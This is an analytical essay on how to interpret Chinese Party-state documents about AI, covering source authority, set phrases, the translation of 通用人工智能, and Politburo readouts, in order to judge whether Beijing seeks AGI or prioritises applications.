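# Reading Chinese Party-state documents on AI: frontier ambition or applied promotion?

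## Chinese official documents and the question asked of them

The Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs, together called the Party-state, set out their policy on artificial intelligence in long-range plans, instructions to ministries, summaries of closed meetings, speeches, and articles in the official press. Foreign analysts rely heavily on these texts because they have few other sources, but they disagree about what the texts show. Some hold the frontier reading, that the state seriously aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, alongside its better-known push for applications. Others hold the applied reading, that Beijing's real priority is spreading usable AI through industry, science and government.

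A few words in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national development programme for 2026 to 2030, have split readers in this way. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, adopted the plan in March 2026, according to the defence-intelligence publisher Janes. One sentence encourages innovation in several AI technologies and ends with a call to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* interpreted this as a declaration. Its author also thought less than half a sentence in a 140-page document was very little for such a big invention, and guessed that the drafters had not understood it. One commenter replied that a five-year plan commits state resources in a way that earlier AI documents did not. Another doubted that the Chinese term means AGI, since it can also mean "general-purpose AI".

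Professional China-watchers were more cautious. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* (2026), called the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but read the verb "explore" as a hedge. The newsletter analysis *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found the mention notable but concluded from its brevity and careful wording that Beijing remains focused on nearer-term applications.

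The clause alone is not enough to answer this question. A reader also needs to know who backs a five-year plan, what officials do with such a phrase, what earlier documents contained, and what the claim "China wants AGI" means.

### Who issues what

The most authoritative texts come from the Party's Central Committee, a body of a few hundred senior members. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the committee's report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, is arguably the most authoritative document in the system. Snape, in *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*, ranks it the same way and notes that Xi Jinping, as general secretary, delivers it on the committee's behalf. The wording is therefore collective, even though Xi reads it out.

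Texts from the Politburo (the Party's top 20-odd leaders) and Xi's own speeches come close behind. According to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*, the Politburo, its smaller Standing Committee and above all Xi make high-level decisions, while central commissions, the Party Secretariat and the State Council carry them out. Politburo meetings are closed. Outsiders get a readout, an official summary that the Xinhua news agency usually publishes, and they often see Xi's remarks only in paraphrase there.

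The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang classes the opinions and plans of the State Council, China's cabinet, as central directives, along with those of the Central Committee. Ang (2023), in *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, puts these directives at the top of the hierarchy of orders. In her account, each carries the collective authority of the central leadership and goes down to local Party committees and governments, which can then mobilise every relevant department. The State Council's Opinions of August 2025, which launched the AI Plus policy of putting AI into every sector, are a central directive.

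A five-year plan is harder to classify. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, traces the 15th plan to detailed guidelines from the Central Committee, which drew on priorities Party leaders had set out earlier. That origin gives the plan considerable authority, and DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford, describes it as a central orienting document for policy through 2030. But it covers the entire economy and society, so most subjects get a line or two. The plans of ministries, provinces and cities give more detail. They are less authoritative on what the leadership thinks but better evidence of what the state will do, because they tend to include tasks, budgets and deadlines.

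Press outlets have their own ranking, based on the standing of the institution behind each one. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the newspaper and, by extension, the Central Committee. Commentary from Xinhua is official but low-level. Party journals can help explain a phrase, but their explanations are not binding. Trivium China, for example, used an article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, to interpret the plan's undefined promise of "extraordinary measures" for technological self-reliance.

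Signed articles by experts come last, even when the expert is eminent. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, printed Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025) on page 7, in a forum section. Both teach at China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. They argued that future operations must treat AGI as a priority. The article is good evidence that people close to the military command think about AGI, but it does not commit the military, let alone the Politburo, to their view.

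### How a phrase becomes a task

Party leaders communicate with their own bureaucracy through *tifa* (提法), approved phrases that officials are supposed to reproduce exactly. Wang (2025), in the RAND study *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes how these phrases are adopted and spread. Leaders first argue over the wording in internal channels. Once they reach at least an ostensible consensus, the propaganda system announces the phrase publicly. Lower officials then repeat it word for word to show loyalty, a practice called *biaotai* (表态). Analysts watch for officials or newspapers that fail to repeat a new phrase, because the omission may signal a dispute.

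If thirty provincial leaders repeat a phrase about AI, they show that the phrase is authoritative and that they are loyal, but they do not provide thirty independent signs of commitment.

Officials must also act on directives, so the wording matters a good deal. Ang used 184 keywords to sort 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017. "Grey" directives are ambiguous or openly invite experiment, "black" ones clearly endorse a course of action, and "red" ones forbid one. About 23 per cent were grey, 20 per cent black and 14 per cent red, and the rest handled logistics. Clear instructions therefore outnumbered ambiguous ones, contrary to the usual picture of vague slogans from Beijing. The exception was new industries, a category that includes AI, where 59 per cent of non-logistical directives were grey, the highest share among 22 policy areas.

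"Explore" (探索) is one of Ang's grey keywords, which suggests that the general AI clause permits and encourages exploration but does not order it. By contrast, one of Ang's red examples, a 2011 directive, capped national water use at 670 billion cubic metres a year. Officials divided the cap into quotas by region, industry and product, and compliance counted in their own evaluations. The general AI clause sets no quantity or date and names no responsible body.

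Grey wording does not mean Beijing is indifferent. In 1979 the State Council issued a grey directive on rural collective enterprises, which urged local governments to find solutions that suited local conditions. By 1984 the experiment had succeeded, a black directive endorsed it, and the number of such enterprises jumped. Beijing may use "explore" when it is starting on something it does not yet understand. However, we cannot judge from one success how often grey directives produce results. Ang also scored whole documents, none later than 2017, so the method does not strictly apply to a single clause from 2026.

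In AI, the State Council's 2017 development plan is the standard example of a central text that officials acted on energetically. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe how the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work while provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies, competing to become national hubs. Officials also redirected existing government venture funds towards AI. Some of this activity reflected local ambition as much as central intention, and follow-through documents always contain a mix of both.

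### Techniques of reading

Western governments developed the basic method to study Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union and later applied it to China. Its premise, according to the former CIA analyst Alice Miller, is that a regime that controls its media uses them as a tool of policy, so analysts can infer what the leadership wants from what the media publish. In *Valedictory* (2018), Miller defended the method against colleagues who thought interviews, leaks and a livelier Chinese press had made it obsolete. Wang thinks it has become more useful under Xi because foreigners have lost access to archives and policymaking institutions.

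The most basic step is to compare successive texts. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* did this and found that many of the plan's formulations on AI came nearly verbatim from the AI Plus document of the previous August. Repeated wording indicates continuity, so the new wording deserves the attention. The reference to AGI stood out in that comparison.

Tracking set phrases takes more background knowledge. The readout of an April 2025 Politburo study session on AI, which CSIS translated under the title *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*..., contains the phrase "new national system", which a newcomer would overlook. It is the official name for mobilising the state, laboratories and firms behind priority technologies, and its use here places AI among them. The same sentence includes a phrase about application-oriented approaches, which illustrates Wang's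 warning that set phrases often join two competing priorities that the Party is meant to pursue together. An analyst who quotes only one half can make the text support either reading.

Word counts are a poor measure of a phrase's importance. China Media Project's *Watchwords the Life of the Party* (2012) describes set phrases as "always used deliberately, never profligately", and the same organisation's *Buzzword Babble* (2022) considers which phrases are worth counting. In Wang's view, a phrase's importance depends on its placement in Party documents and the authority behind it, not on its frequency in any one speech. The brevity of the general AI clause is therefore weaker evidence against its importance than the forum poster assumed. A more useful test is whether ministries and provinces now repeat the clause verbatim, as they would with an established set phrase.

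The order of items in a list can also be informative. From 1964, Chinese media listed the "four modernizations" in a fixed order: agriculture, industry, science and technology, and national defence. In February 1981 they suddenly began listing industry before agriculture, and continued to do so. Miller infers from this consistency that someone had decided on the change. No authoritative explanation ever appeared, so the reason remains a matter of speculation, as it often does when analysts detect a choice from texts alone.

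Omissions are even harder to interpret, because a readout is only a summary of a meeting. Proponents of the applied reading emphasize that the April 2025 readout does not contain the term for general AI, but the term could have been used in the meeting and left out of the readout.

Ranking sources by authority guards against a cruder error. After a phone call between Donald Trump and Taiwan's president in 2016, a *Guardian* headline had Chinese "state media" urging a plan to take Taiwan by force. The source was an editorial in *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid under *People's Daily* which, as The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains, does not represent its parent paper. The usual corrective is a division that Michael Swaine drew up with Miller's help. Swaine, in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* (2012), distinguished:

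- authoritative sources, which explicitly speak for the regime, such as government statements, ministry briefings and *People's Daily* editorials;
- quasi-authoritative sources, chiefly *People's Daily* articles under pen names that pun on an institution, such as Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of the centre";
- non-authoritative sources, which take in nearly all other signed articles and commentary.

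The middle category is shaky. Swaine later demoted Zhong Sheng articles to, at best, a prominent kind of non-authoritative source.

Swaine applied the scheme to China's reaction when the Obama administration shifted attention and forces towards Asia. Only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative items discussed the shift directly, and the official ones were restrained. About a hundred non-authoritative pieces also appeared, many sharply critical. Swaine thought it very likely that senior officials had instructions not to comment, and likely that the leaders privately shared many of the critics' suspicions. This case suggests that official reticence about AGI need not mean lack of interest. Reticence doesn't establish interest either, since leaders also say little about subjects they don't care about.

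According to Miller, Chinese public media convey a line after the leadership has settled it, while the arguments take place in restricted publications. No technique for reading public documents removes this limit. A leadership still undecided about AGI might well produce a short clause with a cautious verb, but so might one that had decided only to humour its scientists.

### Four claims in one

Part of the disagreement comes from the question itself. "China wants AGI" runs together at least four claims:

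- Desire: the leadership would like China to have AGI at some point.
- Nearness: leaders believe AGI is close enough to plan for now.
- Priority: building AGI comes ahead of other uses of money and advanced chips.
- Race: China means to get there before anyone else.

A government that hopes to lead in science can easily endorse AGI in principle. If the clause in the five-year plan refers to AGI at all, it is adequate evidence that the Chinese government does so, but almost no evidence of whether the government believes AGI is near. Even writers who take AGI seriously can be vague about timing. Rong and Hu wrote of preparing for AGI's arrival and gave no date, and the editor warned in an afterword on the same page that people who think they have covered 90 per cent of the road to general AI may barely have passed the first 10.

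Leaders show their priorities only when they have to choose, and scarce chips force China's leaders to choose. According to the translator's introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, acknowledged in January 2026 that American laboratories work with ten to a hundred times more computing power than Chinese ones. Chips for a state AGI project would have to come from somebody else's allocation. Budgets and allocations are therefore better evidence of priority than the adjectives in official documents. They also come closer to what theorists call a costly signal, meaning one that is too expensive to fake for a government that lacks the intention.

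As for the race, the April 2025 readout does include language about taking the lead and gaining an advantage, but this refers to "the field of artificial intelligence", which a country could lead through factories and robots without building AGI. The case for a race also depends partly on whether AGI has priority. Evidence that China wants AGI does not strengthen that case, but evidence that AGI lacks priority weakens it, because with so large a gap in computing power, a plan to reach AGI first would be hard to take seriously unless AGI were also a priority.

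American policy is already being made without these distinctions. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted to approve that November. The first is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under this recommendation, the executive branch would get broad multiyear authority to contract with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would assign a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, to items the AI industry needs.

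The recommendation includes no finding on whether China is trying to build AGI, in any of the four senses. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, interviewed in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to be the first mover. Applied to China, his first remark means at most that it desires AGI. If China turned out to be in no hurry, there could still be a case for moving first, but a crash programme on the wartime model would be much harder to justify.

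The translator of Rong and Hu's article, who reports that most experts doubt China is pursuing AGI, warns that overestimating Beijing's ambitions risks needless escalation and that underestimating its strategic awareness could leave the United States unprepared. How governments judge those ambitions also affects whether they treat controls on computing power as a serious security tool or dismiss them as trade protectionism.

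## What the Chinese term for general AI means

The applied and frontier readings often differ on how to interpret a single term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), most neutrally translated as "general AI". 人工 means man-made and 智能 means intelligence, and together they are the ordinary Chinese word for AI. 通用 combines the characters for "throughout" and "use", and describes things that serve many purposes or many users, such as a general-purpose chip or a common technical standard. The full term literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

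In the English term "artificial general intelligence", "general" modifies "intelligence", which suggests human general intelligence reproduced in a machine. In the Chinese term, the adjective modifies "artificial intelligence" as a whole, so the term can describe any AI that handles many kinds of task. But Chinese researchers also use it for exactly what English speakers call AGI, so a translator can defend either "general AI" or "AGI".

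The choice between "general-purpose AI" and "AGI" matters because the two phrases usually refer to different things. Helen Toner, commenting in the DigiChina forum on a 2025 Politburo readout, listed general-purpose AI among the major developments of recent years, and AGI and superintelligence among potential future ones. A translator who picks one phrase in effect decides whether a Chinese leader was talking about something like ChatGPT or about AI that does not yet exist.

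### The case for treating the terms as equivalent

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the argument over translation is a distraction. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they traced the Chinese term to the AI researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept that a colleague, Ben Goertzel, was popularising in English as "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because people might misconstrue "GAI".

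On this account, the terms were synonyms from the start. Hannas and Chang add that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. They conclude that both sides are "talking the same endgame".

*From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, a 2024 survey by Miao, Wang and colleagues in a Chinese automation journal, follows the Chinese term with "Artificial general intelligence, AGI". An introductory page from the cloud-computing company CTyun gives the term as another name for AI that can do every job a human can.

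Earlier work by the same CSET team, however, points to a looser meaning. For *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents and decided to avoid "AGI" where possible, because people associate it so closely with human-level intelligence. They took 通用人工智能 to mean a search for more broadly capable AI, which might match human intelligence, fall short of it, or exceed it in some or all domains. For this reason, they preferred the Chinese word order to the English. They also hoped that 人工通用智能, a rarer term that follows the order of "AGI", would not become common.

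These two positions are consistent only if "AGI" is itself a loose term. If general AI may fall short of human level, a Chinese document can endorse it without endorsing AGI in the sense that worries foreign governments, even when the two terms appear side by side. "The same endgame" is therefore a stronger claim than the 2022 findings support.

### Scientists and drafters

Who wrote the documents also matters. The 2022 study set out to identify who in China was working towards general AI and describes about 30 organisations, including Baidu Research and Alibaba's DAMO Academy. Researchers at such places read English-language papers and have good reason to use the same vocabulary. The people who draft Politburo readouts write for Party committees and ministries, and may not have kept the researchers' definition when they borrowed the term.

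Some officials and businesspeople have used the term for technology that already exists. In June 2023 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, spoke of the opportunities and challenges "brought by the development of general artificial intelligence", according to CSIS Interpret: China's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023). Wu could have meant a process already under way or one with effects still to come. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet company 360, was clearer. In Huanqiu's *夯实人工智能发展底座*, a report on an AI congress in 2023, Zhou credited large models with a trend towards more general AI, then immediately described general AI as re-encoding and storing knowledge, which is a fair description of a large language model.

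CCID, a think tank under the industry ministry (中国电子信息产业发展研究院, 2025), went further in a set of slides on the "general AI industry". The section on the state of that industry opens with the size and growth of the global market for large language models. "AGI industry" would be a poor translation here, because AGI does not yet exist and so has no current market to measure.

Bracketed acronyms in scientific papers cannot establish what the Politburo means by the term, because people much closer to the ministries use it for products already on sale. Their usage doesn't show that the Politburo uses the term in the same way.

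### The disputed phrase in the 2017 plan

The original text of the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), the New Generation AI Development Plan, contains 通用人工智能 once. It appears in a box listing eight fields of basic theory. The first field, big data intelligence, has five research topics, and the last of these is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. English readers have met this phrase in at least two forms:

- "data-driven common AI data models and theories", in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017);
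- "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical model and theory", in the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' translation, *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017).

The second is closer on one point, since the Chinese has "mathematical models" (数学模型), not "data models". The grammar is a harder problem, because Chinese can stack modifiers in front of a noun without marking which word each one modifies. The phrase could mean mathematical models of general AI, or general mathematical models of AI, which would serve many kinds of AI system. An entry on swarm intelligence in the same box uses 通用 in this second way, to describe computing paradigms. Elsewhere in the plan, the word describes high-end chips, software platforms and technical standards shared by the military and civilians.

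The first parse is perhaps more natural, because 通用人工智能 was already an established term among researchers. Even then, the plan would only name a research topic, one of five in one field of eight. The commenter who questioned the term in the forum thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* relied on an article about this plan. Its author prefers the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and denies that the drafters made AGI a goal. The denial does not depend on the translation, because even if the phrase meant AGI, the plan called only for theories about it.

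The main argument that the phrase signals frontier ambition comes from the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, which treats it as the start of a continuous state pursuit of AGI. But the article later says that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term 通用人工智能, which contradicts its own quotation. It also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力). In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on data that was not used in training, so even narrow systems such as spam filters need it.

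The plan's boldest language about human-level ability is in another passage, where the drafters call for "hybrid enhanced intelligence", a combination of people and machines whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. Anyone who searches only for the disputed term, 通用人工智能, will miss this passage. Searching DigiChina's English text for "general" is also misleading, because the translators used that word for 共性, meaning technologies shared across a field, and translated the plan's single use of 通用人工智能 as "common AI".

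Officials who carried out the plan did not at first treat general AI as a main aim. The first *Science and Technology Innovation 2030* call for proposals of 2020, which solicited projects under the plan, lists five main directions of research, and general AI is not one of them. That had begun to change by 2022, when the *Science and Technology Innovation 2030* draft call invited work on the theory, algorithms and chips for 更为通用的人工智能, "more general artificial intelligence". The word "more" evidently refers to a matter of degree, whereas most people define AGI as a threshold that a system either reaches or doesn't.

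### The Politburo meeting of April 2023

The Politburo met to review the economy on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The readout includes the sentence 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* translates it as a call to attach importance to the development of general artificial intelligence, build an innovation ecosystem and attach importance to preventing risks. According to Heide, no earlier Politburo readout had promoted general AI.

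English-language press coverage made the term sound more dramatic. Jiang and Feng wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that China must "pay attention to the development of AGI", and explained AGI as a more powerful version of current technology. *Consolidate and Expand Development Advantages of New Energy Vehicles* (2023), from the metals-market information service SMM, kept "general artificial intelligence" and paired it with electric cars in the headline. The two appeared together because the leaders were discussing which industries to encourage, and general AI was one of them.

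The verb, 重视, means to regard something as important, and the drafters used it for both development and risk prevention. The sentence sets no task or deadline, so the noun provides almost all of its evidence about ambition.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate on this point between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer argues that everyone was talking about AGI that spring, so the leaders who chose this term must have discussed human-level AI, even if the term can also mean other things. The Skeptic replies that they may have been thinking mostly of large language models, which had just become famous. Neither side has a record of what the leaders discussed.

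The Skeptic has one piece of later evidence, a *People's Daily* commentary published about two months after the meeting. It referred to the Politburo's statement and distinguished specialised AI from general-purpose AI. According to ChinaTalk, the commentary described general-purpose AI as systems that can do multiple tasks, not machines that outthink people, and as still in its "early stages". The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) reported on the same commentary but translated the Politburo's term as "artificial general intelligence", so the two English-language outlets gave readers opposite impressions of the same Chinese term.

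The commentary is better evidence than a scientist's usage, because it appeared in the Party's main newspaper and was written to explain this statement. But a commentary has less authority than an editorial, and it does not bind the Politburo to a definition. The contrast it draws is also less decisive than the Skeptic supposes, because English-speaking writers commonly introduce AGI by contrasting it with "narrow" AI, which is much the same distinction. And if general-purpose AI was only in its early stages in 2023, the commentator presumably expected it to become much more capable.

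A second official definition suggests a somewhat higher bar. Heide notes that the state-run *Economic Daily*, quoting the Politburo's statement, defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition doesn't use human ability as a benchmark, but most people would not have credited the chatbots of 2023 with autonomy and creativity.

Heide's interpretation does not depend on choosing between the two English phrases. In the weeks after the meeting, Beijing's municipal government issued plans for general AI that concentrated on large models and the computing power and data to train them, with some research into reasoning, agents and alternative methods. Heide saw these plans as a shift towards the kind of technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. The most plausible reading of the April sentence seems to be similar, that the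 leaders endorsed the line of research that had produced ChatGPT without having to decide how far it would go. Because OpenAI was aiming for AGI, their endorsement was compatible with that goal but did not amount to adopting it.

### Terms mistaken for AGI

Several other Chinese terms resemble 通用人工智能 or are used in its place, and some analysts have mistakenly counted them as references to AGI.

| Term | Literal English | Usual meaning |
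|---|---|---|
| 通用大模型 | general-purpose large model | A large model built for many uses, as opposed to one for a single industry |
| 通用技术 | general-purpose technology | A technology, such as electricity, that spreads through the whole economy |
| 强人工智能 | strong AI | AI that can do whatever people can; often a synonym for AGI |
| 超级智能 or 超人工智能 | superintelligence | AI far more capable than people |

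The first of these causes the most confusion. In June 2025 China's industry ministry told its units to coordinate the development of "general large models and industry-specific large models". The Jamestown Foundation took this as a sign that AGI had been written into national industrial strategy. But the ministry was contrasting "general" with "industry-specific", so a general model here is one that different industries can use, such as a hospital and a steelworks. China already had many such models by then, and planning for more is consistent with the applied reading.

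The term "strong AI" is closer in meaning to AGI than 通用人工智能 is, but it is easier to overlook. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 of a transition from weak AI to strong AI. A search for 通用人工智能 alone would not find that statement. The Chinese text, which the technology site Laoyaoba reposted, also says that AI has the typical features of a 通用技术 (general-purpose technology), a phrase that looks like a reference to human-level AI but here makes an economic point about productivity.

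Confusing AGI with superintelligence leads to mistakes in the other direction. ChinaTalk's Skeptic objects that the Politburo's term need not mean AGI "in the sense of 'superintelligence'". This is true, but superintelligence is too high a standard. A government could reject superintelligence as fantasy and still want machines that match people at most work. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, distinguishes the two. ChinaTalk quotes Wu as defining AGI by the ability to perform more than 80 per cent of human capabilities. In September 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation, Wu called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. He used the English abbreviations "AGI" and "ASI" in Chinese sentences, so his meaning does not depend on how 通用 is read.

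### Deciding what the term means in a given document

No single translation will fit every text, but a reader can usually narrow the meaning by checking five things, starting with the most reliable.

1. Does the document define the term? The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with state backing, has the task of building "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. "AGI" is a fair translation of what it pursues. CSET nonetheless published a talk by its director, Song-Chun Zhu, under the title *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which, if anything, understates the aim.

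2. What stands next to it? Words like "industry" and "application" suggest technology that exists, while "path" suggests something not yet reached. Beijing's 2023 measures speak of exploring new paths to general AI through robotics and brain-inspired systems, which implies a destination beyond current large models. Neighbouring items in a list help as well. In one funding round the industry ministry grouped general AI with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, so officials there seem to have regarded it as one emerging industry among several.

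3. Did the author add English in brackets? If so, the author's meaning is fairly clear, at least for that document. Brackets that a translator or analyst has added are no evidence at all. When an English-language article prints "AGI (通用人工智能)", the reader learns only how its writer translates the term.

4. Is there an official English version? It counts for more than a newspaper's translation or a machine's, because the issuing body chose the words. Often it won't resolve the question, though. The Beijing institute's English name keeps the Chinese word order, and "general artificial intelligence" is nearly as ambiguous as the original.

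5. Did an official outlet explain the term later? The authority of the outlet matters here, and so does the date. The *People's Daily* commentary is a good guide to how the Party press understood general AI in mid-2023, when the best-known example was a chatbot. It is a weaker guide to a document from 2026, since the technology has changed so much in between.

When these checks conflict, a definition in the document itself should outweigh the rest. When they do little to settle the meaning, as with the clause in the 2026 five-year plan, "general AI" is the safest translation because it preserves an ambiguity the drafters may have intended.

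## Politburo study sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025

The Politburo has devoted two study sessions to AI, on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. Neither readout contains the term for general AI. Analysts have therefore had to infer the leaders' intentions from the headlines, the choice of lecturers, a few strong adjectives and apparent omissions.

### How a session works

A session lasts about two hours. An expert lectures for about 80 minutes, questions and discussion take 30, and closing remarks take the last 10, according to *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a background brief from the National University of Singapore. The Politburo and other senior officials attend, usually in Huairen Hall, inside the leadership's compound in Beijing.

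Study session topics follow the general secretary's priorities. According to ChinaTalk's account of the 2025 session, Party functionaries pick an expert and work with them until the lecture suits those priorities. A professor who spoke on historical materialism in 2013 recalled more than three months of preparation, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. If the April 2025 session took that long to prepare, work began around January, just as the Chinese company DeepSeek was becoming famous for its models. ChinaTalk thinks DeepSeek prompted the session. The dates fit, but ChinaTalk offers no other evidence.

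Teaching the leaders is only one purpose of these meetings. The scholar Yiyi Lu, in a passage reproduced in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), listed several others: sending signals to lower officials, forging consensus at the top, helping carry out policy and improving the leaders' image. ChinaTalk likewise finds that sessions usually settle and broadcast a view the leader already holds. Lower officials respond quickly. About a week after the April 2025 session, Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* described provincial leaders scrambling to show their alignment with it. Ministries may also cite a session years later, as the industry ministry did in its 2021 guidance on blockchain, which cited a 2019 session.

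The readout covers the lecture and discussion in one sentence, so on the Singapore timetable about 110 of the 120 minutes stay private, including the lecturer's policy recommendations. Television footage adds a few details. Bill Bishop noted in his newsletter, Sinocism, that He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, did not appear in the April 2025 video, and took this as another sign that He Weidong was in trouble.

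### What a readout leaves out

Xi's remarks are also heavily cut, and for one recent session outsiders can see how by comparing the readout with the published speech. On 30 January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries", with a lecture by Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Xinhua published a readout the next day, available in English as CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. Four months later *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's flagship journal, published the speech, as CGTN (2026) had announced.

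The Chinese text of the speech has roughly 1,900 characters and would take nine or ten minutes to read aloud. It may be close to everything Xi said in the closing slot, although editors could have revised it before publication. The readout's version of his remarks is less than half as long. Its drafters seem to have mainly cut text, since most of the sentences they kept match the speech almost word for word.

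Some of what the readout's drafters deleted was harmless. In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Xi (2026) named the fields that should become new sources of growth: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI that operates robots and other machines) and 6G. The readout mentions only "primary directions", but any official could look up the list because the Central Committee had already published it. The drafters also removed a call for "extraordinary measures" to break foreign chokeholds on technology, and a warning to local governments not to follow fashion and waste money.

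The cut to Xi's remarks on risk was more serious. In the readout, he asks officials to "guard against related risks". In the speech, he wanted a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to anticipate dangers including ethical lapses, misuse of data and technology getting out of control (技术失控). Anyone who read only the readout would have thought he had no particular danger in mind.

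### The two AI readouts compared

The table uses DigiChina's translation of the 2018 readout and CSIS's bilingual text of the 2025 readout, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Advance the healthy development of new-generation AI | Self-reliance; "application-oriented approaches" (突出应用导向); healthy and orderly development | Self-reliance and applications are new to the title; "healthy" repeated |
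| Speaker | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University | New speaker of similar standing |
| Basic theory | Strengthen it; support scientists who enter the "no man's land" beyond the frontier; seek disruptive breakthroughs | Weaknesses remain; China needs breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools; AI should transform scientific research | Goal repeated; "no man's land" dropped; AI-led research new |
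| Chips and software | Keep "critical and core technologies" in China's own hands | Concentrate on high-end chips and basic software; build an autonomous, controllable system | Goal repeated; named targets new |
| Applications | Industry, education, medicine, housing, transport, elder care, government services, smart cities, public security | Upgrade traditional industries; open up emerging and future industries | Industry repeated; the list of social and government uses dropped |
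| Competition | Gain the initiative in global competition; occupy the high ground | Take the lead and gain an advantage (占领先机、赢得优势) | Repeated in new words |
| Risk | Analyse and prevent potential risks; keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; monitoring, warning and emergency response; the same three adjectives | Adjectives repeated; "unprecedented" and the warning system new |
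| International cooperation | None | AI as an international public good; help for the Global South; shared rules and standards | New |

Xi's language about science was, if anything, bolder in 2018. He urged researchers to enter "no man's land", which others translate as "uncharted zones", and in the same passage called for China to march in the front ranks of AI theory. By 2025 the tone was more practical and more concerned with supply. The drafters admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and named the technologies. American controls on chip exports, which began between the two sessions, are the obvious explanation.

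English translations differ on this point. CSET's version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) leaves out the sentence about those weaknesses, so Xi tells officials to face "disparities" without saying what they are. The sentence appears in the Chinese text and in Xinhua's official English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025).

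The translations also differ in how competitive they make Xi sound. CSET translates 赢得优势 as "win superiority", CSIS as "gain an advantage" and Xinhua as "secure a competitive edge". 优势 is the everyday Chinese word for an advantage. Xinhua's English is milder on this phrase but stronger on applications, where it translates 突出 as "prioritize". 突出 means to give something prominence, which an official can do for applications without putting them ahead of everything else.

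### How specialists read the 2025 text

DigiChina published its forum a few days after the session and linked to CSET's translation, though some contributors translated key phrases themselves. The contributors read the same page and a half of text but came to quite different conclusions about AGI.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that Beijing prefers adoption to AGI and thinks it can win its competition with the United States through adoption, without a race to AGI. Loke relied on the readout's attention to applications and connected it to the "Four Orientations", Xi's 2020 formula for what research should serve. This reading requires an assumption, because the readout never contrasts adoption with AGI. Xi also makes breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools the condition for taking the lead and gaining an advantage, and adds chips and software in the next sentence.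 Industrial use comes a paragraph later. The first of the Four Orientations is the world's scientific frontier, and the economy is second. Loke has better evidence from outside the readout. After ChatGPT appeared, the government widened access to data and computing power and did not concentrate key resources on chosen AGI champions.

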